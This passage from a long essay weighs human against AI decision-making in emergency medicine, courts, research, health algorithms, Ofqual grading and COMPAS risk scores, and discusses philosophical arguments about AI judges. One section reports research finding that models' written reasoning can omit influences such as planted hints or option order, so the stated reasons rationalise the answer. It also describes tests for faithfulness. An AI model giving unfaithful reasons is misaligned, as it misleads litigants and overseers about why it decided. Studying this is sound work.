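The physicians in the emergency study were giving second opinions, so the study did not test whether patients fare better when a model decides. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding whom to treat first, whom to admit and what to do immediately, none of which requires the exact diagnosis. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Arjun Manrai, one of the senior researchers, says the model worked only from text, while doctors also listen to patients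 and read scans. He adds that his team's tests on images show rapid improvement. The model dates from 2024 and is well behind those of late 2026, so the result more likely understates than overstates what AI can now do on such cases.

### Judges

In law it is harder to agree on what counts as a better decision. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Prompts telling GPT-4o to behave more like a judge had no effect.

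Posner and Saran then gave GPT-5 a test that 61 federal judges had taken. In the test, described in the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and the court must choose which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must apply a looser standard, which on these facts points to the law of the drivers' home state. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

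A few months earlier, researchers had given several models of GPT-4.1's generation the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the models' legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time, although their documents could look professional to a lay reader. That was good evidence against letting those models decide appeals, but it is weak evidence about newer ones, given the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on the choice-of-law test.

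The judges' 52% may also reflect more than error. The experiment tied the form of each state's law to its content, so some judges may have chosen the law they thought gave the fairer result. Posner and Saran consider it a strength of human judges that they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad decision. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" after noting that students apply rules as rigidly as the models do.

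Aristotle meant equity to solve this problem, and *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested for it directly. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions were much less noisy than people's, but people balanced legal rules against the justice of the case and the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to be just ignored the law. Asking for reasons made little difference. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since tried to address much the same weakness by training for judgement in cases that instructions don't cover. Still, if judges should balance law and justice, this is the clearest evidence that people did something better than a language model in legal decisions.

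In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from AI. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that the AI answers won three-quarters of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Explaining contract law well is some evidence of legal understanding, but the study did not ask anyone to rule on a dispute.

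### Researchers

Choosing which experiment to run also seems to call for judgement, because no rule specifies the next step and a wrong choice wastes time and money. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested AI models against 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as how to select training data. Models and experts described their experiments in words and the same coding program ran them, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Models and experts each had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

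Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, measured by the computing time each needed to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between problems. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later disregarded any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check its result. Even so, Opus 5.5, the best model, beat the experts overall on these problems.

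Human judgement might matter more in ordinary research, where success is harder to measure. Each problem in the test came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two earlier models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. No expert attempted that version, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

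The experts did not choose the problems either, and picking a problem worth solving may be the larger part of a scientist's judgement. The experiments also did not test originality well. The researchers used another model to classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and found none with a component new to the literature. All the human solutions also fell into the categories of existing, combined or modified methods.

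*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) looked at an earlier stage of research, before any results come in. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed 415 experiments and ranked their own proposals. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the first experiment each model wrote. No people took part, so the study is evidence of a limit in the models but doesn't show that people would choose better.

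### Where people still do better

Meehl himself described a case where nobody should trust the formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in its data, but anyone who hears the news knows that he will stay at home.

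Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings in Houston fitted none of the simple models that otherwise described that magistrate's decisions well. When Manchanda and colleagues read the records of a sample of these rulings, they traced every one to an error in the data, a charge outside the county that the dataset lacked, or a detail that the magistrate had heard about the case. This is firm evidence that the magistrates knew things the data did not contain, but weaker evidence that they used that knowledge well, because the researchers again lacked data on outcomes.

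Older studies give some reason to doubt that extra information helps people outperform formulas. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed comparisons in which clinicians had information that the formula lacked, such as interviews, and found no advantage for the clinicians. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included interviews. People are right to override a formula when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out, but they also override it for facts that they wrongly think are decisive.

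Language models reduce this human advantage but do not remove it. A model that reads the transcript of a bail hearing can consider a job offer or a sick child that no database records, but only if someone mentioned it and it was written down. A doctor at the bedside may also notice something the patient does not think to report. People therefore keep an advantage wherever they can find things out for themselves and the model depends on what they pass on.

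Another reason to expect people to do better is that conditions change. Before a 2019 court settlement, Harris County used a rigid schedule that tied release to the ability to pay. An algorithm trained on those years would have learned to keep poor defendants in jail. Manchanda and colleagues used only cases from 2020 onwards. New York also restricted cash bail in 2020, after Kleinberg's data ended. A magistrate can read a new rule and apply it the next morning, whereas a formula fitted to old decisions needs new decisions to learn from. A language model can read the new rule too, but it may keep following the old pattern. This argument rests mainly on how such systems learn. None of the comparisons described here tested whether people or algorithms adjust faster when conditions change, so the evidence for this human advantage is weaker than the evidence about missing facts.

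Comparisons like these also tend to focus on decisions that researchers can score. They can check whether a diagnosis was right or a defendant returned to court, and on such tasks the best AI systems now often match or beat professionals. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether a parole board was right to release a prisoner with a 30% chance of reoffending. If he reoffends, the board may have wrongly thought him safe, or it may have known the risk and decided he deserved the chance.

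## Can an accurate prediction settle what ought to be done?

A parole board that knows a prisoner has a 30% chance of reoffending still has to decide whether it would be worse to release someone who reoffends or to detain someone who wouldn't. The people who built the tool that produced the 30% also made value choices when they decided what it would predict, which data would stand in for that, and how to check whether its errors fall fairly on different groups. An algorithm can predict its target very accurately even if people chose the wrong target.

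Zuiderveen Borgesius contrasts spam filters with software that sorts job applications to find good employees. People roughly agree which messages are spam, but a company could define good employees as those who sell the most or as those who are rarely late. If people from immigrant families are poorer on average, live further from work and often get stuck in traffic, software that selects for punctuality will put them at a disadvantage, even if they do the job better. Even if the software predicted lateness perfectly, the company would still have to defend its decision to care so much about lateness.

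### Health cost and health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

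The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's healthcare costs for the next year from one year's insurance claims, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors all reduce the care that Black patients receive. If so, software that predicted cost correctly would underestimate their need.

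Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms in the same way and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was total cost, 21% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each algorithm was the best of the three at predicting its own target and did reasonably well on the other two, so accuracy alone was no reason to prefer one of them.

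They also simulated a selection with no racial gap in health by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which are unavailable when a prediction is made, so the retrained algorithms are a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

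The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Much of the industry predicted cost, and one purpose of these programmes is to save money. A hospital that cared only about saving money might reasonably have kept the old target. Calling the result a bias requires a judgement that the programme's purpose is to help the sick.

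### Grades for exams that nobody sat

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. These included A-levels, which English students take at about 18 and universities use to select applicants. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to award grades another way, and its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. The submitted grades would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and Ofqual trusted the rankings more. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

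Ofqual's model relied on each school's past results. For each subject, it predicted the spread of grades at the school from earlier years, adjusted for how well the new students had done in previous exams, and assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If nobody at a school had achieved an A* in chemistry for years, and the class of 2020 looked much like earlier classes, the model would predict no A*, so the school's best chemist would not get one, however good her work. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years as well, the statistics were unreliable and the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

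Ofqual reported that the model put 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades below the teachers' assessment, nearly all by one grade. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The exception for small classes helped private schools, where the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

Students received their results on 13 August. Four days later Ofqual reversed its decision and gave each student the higher of the model's grade and their school's estimate. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor apologised for causing "real anguish" and damaging public confidence. Ofqual had foreseen one of the main problems, though the UK government blamed anomalies that it said Ofqual had not anticipated. At a hearing that September, recorded in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact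 of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Taylor said that Ofqual had spent a lot of time on the problem of strong pupils at weak schools. It had concluded that identifying them would take human judgement, and so an appeals process.

When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, it predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. This was not very precise, since a one-grade difference can lose a student a university place. But Taylor gave the committee an example of a problem that would remain even if the predictions were precise. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B. A model designed to keep national results steady has to give about 200 of them Bs, although all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A students.

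Getting the most individual grades right can conflict with getting the total number of each grade right. If Ofqual gave all 1,000 students an A, it would be right about 800 of them, but it would award 200 more As than the exams would have. If it gave 800 As and 200 Bs, and the teachers' ranking did not help to tell these students apart, the total would be correct but only 680 students would get the right grade (640 of the As and 40 of the Bs). Ofqual preferred the correct total because the education secretary had directed it to keep results similar to earlier years. That protected the next year's candidates, who would be competing for places with the class of 2020. But because of this policy, some students received a B for a bad day they never had, and the prediction could not settle whether that was fair.

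Taylor and the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, also disagreed about whether the model had hurt poorer students. Halfon said that at grade C and above the gap between the teachers' grades and the model's was 10.42% for students from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. Taylor replied that strong candidates from disadvantaged communities did better, relative to others, under the model than under the teachers' grades alone. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) suggests both could be right. The model reduced better-off students' results more at A and A* and poorer students' results more at lower grades, so which effect matters depends on which students one is worried about.

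### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Sometimes no tool can satisfy two reasonable ideas of fairness at once. Suppose a risk tool sorts two groups of 100 defendants into high and low risk. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20. The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, because 60% of people rated high risk reoffend and 10% of those rated low risk do. For these rates to produce 50 and 20 reoffenders, the tool must rate 80 people in the first group as high risk and 20 in the second.

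| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| High-risk ratings | 80 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Harmless people with a high-risk rating | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk rating | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A judge could call this tool fair because a high-risk rating means the same thing whoever receives it. But a harmless person in the first group could call it unfair, because harmless people in her group have a 64% chance of a high-risk rating, compared with 10% for harmless people in the second group.

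A different tool could equalise the error rates. Suppose that in both groups it wrongly flags 20% of harmless people and misses 20% of reoffenders. In the first group it then flags 40 reoffenders and 10 harmless people, so 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In the second it flags 16 of each, so only 50% reoffend. Harmless people now face the same risk of a wrong rating in either group, but people rated high-risk are more likely to reoffend if they belong to the first. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same rating differently.

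Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two cannot go together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its high-risk people who reoffend, and m the share of its reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then f, the share of harmless people whom the tool wrongly rates as high risk, is:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

This gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.96, or 64%, for the first group in the table and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10%, for the second. If two groups have the same v but different p, they cannot have both the same f and the same m, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone.

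Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of experienced judges would face the same conflict.

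These results explained a dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that Northpointe sold to American courts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's figures support this, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with medium or high ratings went on to reoffend.

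Both sides were describing the same tool correctly. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the same share of high-risk defendants had reoffended in each group, and the ratings had missed the same share of reoffenders, the difference in reoffending rates alone would have made wrong high-risk ratings about 1.6 times as common among Black defendants who did not reoffend as among white defendants who did not. The actual ratio was about 1.9. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, but made little difference to the rates of wrong ratings that ProPublica had criticised.

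Neither side disputed the target, although it has the same weakness as health cost. These figures count a new arrest as reoffending. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, people who live there will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and some of the gap between 51% and 39% will reflect that difference in policing. Obermeyer and colleagues could check cost against patients' medical records, but nobody has a comparable record of crimes that police never discovered.

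Which errors matter more also depends on what officials do with the rating. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to direct help to people, as Louisiana first did with the TIGER score. If COMPAS were used this way, a high-risk rating would be a benefit, and the white reoffenders it rated low risk would have the most reason to complain. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

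### Biased people and biased software

Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, told the Harvard Gazette that panic about AI injecting bias into everyday life is overstated, because human decisions in business have always been full of bias. He argued that well-designed software for screening CVs lets employers consider more applicants and leaves less room for favouritism. Sandel disagreed. He accepts that people are biased, but thinks software makes their biases harder to challenge, because its predictions seem to have "an objective status".

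A British medical school's experience in the 1980s supports both Fuller and Sandel. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how the school built a program to sort applications, using its past admissions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the staff had. Fuller could point out that those applicants would have fared no better with the staff. Sandel could reply that the program turned the habits of particular people into the school's standard procedure.

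The health study bears more directly on both claims. Doctors had the final say over most places in the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and choosing those among them whom a health-based algorithm predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9%. So the doctors did very little to correct the software. The study did not test whether they trusted the score too much, as Sandel would expect, or lacked the time or information to do better.

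In England, however, the software's apparent objectivity persuaded hardly anybody. One likely reason is that every student knew the model had graded them and had a teacher's opinion to compare with its grade. Patients whom the health software passed over had no second opinion and probably did not know they had a score. If this explains the difference, Sandel's worry applies most to decisions people never see.

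### Are an algorithm's value choices easier to correct?

Fuller's argument can go further. An algorithm has a definite target that somebody wrote down, whereas an admissions tutor may not know what she is looking for. Once researchers could see what the health software predicted, they could show what was wrong with it. The remedy required only different data for the target, and the manufacturer could in principle supply the corrected software to every hospital at once. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would take much longer. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind "are fixable".

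But they had unusual access to the software's inputs, target and results, and most commercial algorithms are closed to outsiders. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula took account of education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. Openness is not enough either. The health industry knew that its tools predicted cost, and even judged their accuracy by how well they predicted it. Ofqual consulted on its approach to grading before using it, but people can read a rule without realising how it will affect them, and the objections that led Ofqual to abandon it came after students saw their results.

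Algorithms therefore make value choices easier to find and change, provided outsiders can inspect them and the owner is willing to act. Some problems remain after any correction. No new target will satisfy both ideas of fairness in the COMPAS dispute, so somebody has to choose between them. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, add that in some settings a better algorithm would "paper over" a system that needs fundamental change. Their example is predictive policing, where greater accuracy would do nothing about officers who have no stake in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

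### Could a model learn the values too?

If these choices express what people value, a model might learn those values as it learns everything else. The medical school's program did this crudely, learning what the staff had valued in applicants, including preferences the school would have been ashamed to write down. A developer who wanted a model to learn people's better values would have to train it on something other than their past decisions, such as their considered answers to hard cases.

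The developer would then face the same choices. The target could be what people choose, what they say, or what they would say after long reflection, and the developer might use survey answers as a proxy for any of these. Fairness would depend on whether everyone's answers should count equally or whether those of people likely to be jailed should count for more. A model cannot learn these choices from its training data, because they determine which data it gets. It could advise on them, but no later event would show whether the advice was right, just as none shows whether a parole board was right to take a risk on a prisoner.

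People's values also change when they see what their principles imply. If a pollster had asked in the spring of 2020 whether A-level grades should keep their value from year to year, many people would probably have said yes, and a model trained on those answers would have predicted support for Ofqual's policy. A better model might have predicted the anger in August, but the education secretary would still have had to decide whether to give in to it or defend the policy for the sake of the next year's candidates.

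## If a machine decides correctly, does it matter that no person decided?

People have to choose the values behind a decision, but they need not apply them to every case themselves. Suppose legislators settle what a law is for, and a computer then applies it correctly to everyone. Even the people it decides against get the decision the law requires. According to the standing argument, those people are still missing something, because nobody can answer for what happened to them.

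Courts are a good place to test whether it matters that no person decided. They give the losing side a hearing, a judge and often written reasons. These may matter only because they help courts decide correctly. If so, nobody would be owed them when a machine could decide correctly without them. Or courts may owe them to people whatever the result.

### Judging by results

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that results are what count. He adapts Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. In his version, a program and a group of average judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of legal experts would compare them without knowing which were the program's. If the program's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the judges' did, Volokh would in principle let it decide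 cases. It would only have to match the average of the judges it replaced.

Volokh chooses persuasion as the standard because nobody has an objective measure of legal correctness. Readers who are convinced by an opinion think it is right, so they can hardly complain that its writer is bad at judging. Volokh does not mind how the writer reached the opinion. He imagines two computer judges: Hal, which applies the rules of law step by step, and Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against earlier cases. If experts found Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, Volokh would prefer Robby. He describes a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as "means to an end", the end being fair, sound and efficient results.

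In his 2019 book *Online Courts and the Future of Justice*, Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, uses the term "AI fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it.

This view is persuasive largely because human judges are so inconsistent. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, cites a study of American asylum cases that were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. An applicant assigned to the stricter judge would take little comfort in knowing that a person had decided the case.

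Volokh's test was a thought experiment when he wrote. Since then, GPT-5 has done better than federal judges at choosing the legally correct law to apply, and law professors have usually preferred AI answers on contract law to their colleagues' answers. Neither experiment involved full opinions in real cases, but a program that could pass Volokh's test no longer seems far off.

Under Volokh's standard, though, a program might pass while deciding wrongly. It would write the best argument for each possible result and then choose the result with the most persuasive one. A skilled advocate can win with a bad case, and so could a program that was much better at arguing than its readers were at spotting flaws. Volokh admits that the experts on his panel would have biases and fall for fallacies, but he points out that we rely on equally fallible people to choose human judges. That is a good answer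 as long as the program argues about as well as a judge, but it gets weaker as the program becomes more persuasive than a judge.

### Plato's two doctors

Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, objects that the advocates of algorithmic judging would replace what judges do in hard cases rather than improve it. That may be true, but the replacement could still be better, so an opponent has to say what people in court would lose.

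In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas starts from a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors mostly treat slaves. They work by trial and error, rush from patient to patient, and prescribe "with all the arrogance of a tyrant", without listening or explaining. Free doctors investigate how the disease began, discuss it with the patient and the patient's friends, and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas thinks the way slave doctors learn resembles that of a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of data.

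Plato's free doctor probably also cures more people, since he learns from his patients and they cooperate with him. Volokh could therefore prefer him for his results alone. The example supports Tasioulas's view only if we assume both doctors cure the same number of people. Even then, many of us would rather have the free doctor, because he treats us as people who can understand our own illness and decide what to do about it.

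Tasioulas applies this idea to the rule of law, using a modest account from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. On this account, laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey. They should not apply to the past, and officials should decide as the announced laws require. The account leaves out democracy, mercy and equity (correcting a rule in a case it does not suit). Tasioulas chooses such a short list partly to give machines their best chance, because they seem most likely to do better than people at following rules consistently.

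In his view, these requirements exist mainly to respect rational autonomy, which is people's capacity to step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against doing something, and act on their conclusion. People who know the rules in advance can take them into account when planning, and officials who then decide on other grounds spoil those plans.

Volokh could accept all of this, since a machine whose decisions always matched the law would spoil nobody's plans. But Tasioulas thinks it also matters how a decision comes to match the law. He compares this with choosing a life partner, an example Sandel also used. We have reason to choose well, and also reason to make the choice ourselves, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The comparison is limited because nobody in court decides their own case, so Tasioulas has to show what people gain from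 the way someone else decides it. He thinks they gain an explanation, a judge who answers for the decision, and a kind of reciprocity with that judge.

### What an explanation has to do

A judge's reasons help the losing side understand the decision, check it against the law and challenge it if it is wrong. They also give that side some assurance that the judge considered its arguments. Tasioulas has four worries about whether a machine could provide such reasons.

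An explanation may be unavailable because a company keeps its software secret or because even the engineers don't know why a neural network reached its result. An available explanation may be too technical for people who have not studied machine learning. Even one they can follow may not be the kind that justifies a decision. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. He also describes Lex Machina, which predicts the results of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. A company might be more likely to lose before a particular judge, but that is not a reason to rule against it.

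Tasioulas's remaining worry is that a machine could produce a proper legal justification that played no part in its decision, which he suggests would be "fool's gold". Volokh accepts this possibility. His AI judge would give reasons that support its decision, whether or not they produced it. Someone who wants to appeal has cause to object. If she refutes the reasons that led a judge to a decision, the judge no longer has grounds for it. If the stated reasons played no part, she has refuted something the machine composed to fit the result, and whatever produced that result could produce the same one in the next case. Volokh could answer that an appeal court should ask whether the decision is right, not what caused it.

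Language models write in ordinary legal language and cite the facts and rules that a judge would cite, so they can give anybody a readable explanation that looks like the right kind. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that this appearance is misleading. Even if a system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. If he is right, a model could write an excellent opinion that doesn't explain why it reached its decision.

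### Do a model's reasons explain its answers?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the question or changed the order of multiple-choice options. These changes influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In such cases the reasoning was at least partly a rationalisation of an answer that had other causes.

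Researchers also insert a mistake into a model's reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend much on the reasoning. The results of these tests varied by model and task.

Newer kinds of model seem to give more faithful accounts of their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three models trained to reason step by step, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than their counterparts without that training. The comparison tested only one kind of influence, a hint about which answer the user favoured. Models can also look faithful while leaving out factors that mattered, and how often this happens varies sharply between model families.

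These findings matter for courts because irrelevant factors can influence a model's legal decisions too, as the order of the evidence did in the experiments by Bessis and colleagues. If a model convicts someone partly because the damaging evidence came last, and its opinion discusses only how strong that evidence was, the opinion omits a reason for the conviction that the defendant would want to know.

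The experiments with hints and reordered options show that a convincing explanation is not evidence of its own accuracy. This is a problem for Volokh's test, because his panel would see only the opinions. The experiments used general test questions and models older than those of late 2026, so they don't establish how often a current model's legal opinion would misstate the reasons for its decision.

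*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a better check. A researcher changes the factors that a model's reasoning presents as decisive and sees whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model refuses bail and gives two missed court dates as the decisive reason. The court could rerun the case with a perfect attendance record. If the model still refused, the missed dates were not decisive. The paper also suggests using such checks in training, so that models learn to give more faithful reasons.

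Nobody can rerun a human judge in this way, because she will remember the case. We also have grounds to doubt the reasons judges give. Volokh writes that people often cannot say with confidence why they reached a judgement, especially about whether to believe a witness. They react first and then look for an explanation that will persuade others. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant influenced the federal judges, although it had no legal bearing on the appeal. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, argues that the main style of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and that this follows naturally from the mental processes that let people make complex decisions.

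Tasioulas accepts that judges often fall short, but replies that human judging at least could meet the ideal, and that this gives people a reason for hope that a machine cannot give. For explanations, that reply is weaker than it was in 2023. If developers can train models to give more faithful reasons, machines could also do better, and outsiders can measure their progress.

Juries raise a different problem for Tasioulas, because they normally give no reasons. Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal points this out in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*. If the public accepts juries, she suggests, the trouble with automated decisions may be that they lack the human and moral framework people associate with justice, rather than that they lack explanations. A jury hears the evidence in public, under a judge's direction, but its verdict is still unexplained, so a fair decision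 does not always require an explanation.

### Answering for a decision

Tasioulas thinks a machine would fall short even if its explanations were perfect. A human judge commits herself to the law, and to each decision as what the law requires. She can therefore take responsibility for the decision, and a litigant who thinks it badly wrong can still value that somebody took responsibility for it. According to Tasioulas, a machine can't do the same because it can't stand back and decide whether to commit itself to the law at all.

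Somebody always decides to install the machine, and other people choose its training data and check its performance. Tasioulas calls this vitally important, but says that these people are accountable more diffusely, to everyone the system affects. A judge is accountable more directly to the person in front of her. None of Louisiana's legislators had to explain to Calvin Alexander why he in particular should stay in prison.

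His claim that machines cannot commit themselves is harder to assess now. He had in mind systems that pursue whatever goal their programmers give them. A language model can discuss whether a law deserves obedience, and a functionalist might say that a model which reasoned about this and consistently acted on its conclusion was committed in the only sense that matters. But answerability also depends on what others can do to the person who decides. Colleagues can criticise a judge, an appeal court can embarrass her, and in extreme cases a legislature can remove her, and she has reason to care about this. A court can withdraw a model, but we have no good reason to think the model loses anything by it.

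Judges don't always provide much of what Tasioulas values. Volokh notes that they often issue one-line decisions because they have no time to write more. A judge is responsible for such a decision but has said almost nothing about it to the person who receives it. Tasioulas's argument is strongest where judges have time to listen and explain, so it supports giving them that time as well as keeping human judges.

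### Standing in the defendant's place

For Tasioulas, reciprocity means that judges and citizens recognise each other as people who can understand the law and act on it. In a trial, the parties argue about what the law required of them, and the judge responds with a decision. Tasioulas sees the jury as a way of widening this reciprocity, because it lets people with no legal training take part in judging.

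Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base a different argument on the jury. They think anyone who judges should also be liable to judgement. A juror and a defendant could have been in each other's places, so the juror can say that the decision "reflects constraints that we have decided to impose on ourselves", even though someone else has to bear them this time. A machine could not say this, because it will never be on trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

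In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say their argument gives a reason to keep some decisions with people even if machines become superior in every practical respect. The argument also explains why juries might be fair without giving reasons. Frank Pasquale, reviewing their 2019 article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that people deserve to plead their case to someone who can grasp at a gut level what prison would be like.

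The principle does not fit existing courts very well, however. An American citizen who hears asylum cases cannot be deported, and a juvenile court judge is too old to be a defendant there. If judges must be subject to the kinds of decisions they make, these judges fail the test along with the machines. A defender could loosen the principle to require only that a judge be the kind of being who can suffer from a court's decision. Machines would still fail, but the judge and the defendant could no longer truthfully say that they might have changed places.

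Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve differently. Suppose one purpose is to stop powerful people from imposing burdens that they would never accept themselves, as human judges who stood above the law might do. If citizens voted to put themselves and everyone else, rich or poor, under the same machine, they would be accepting the burdens they imposed. The machine's decisions would reflect constraints that the citizens had chosen for themselves, even though no citizen made those decisions.

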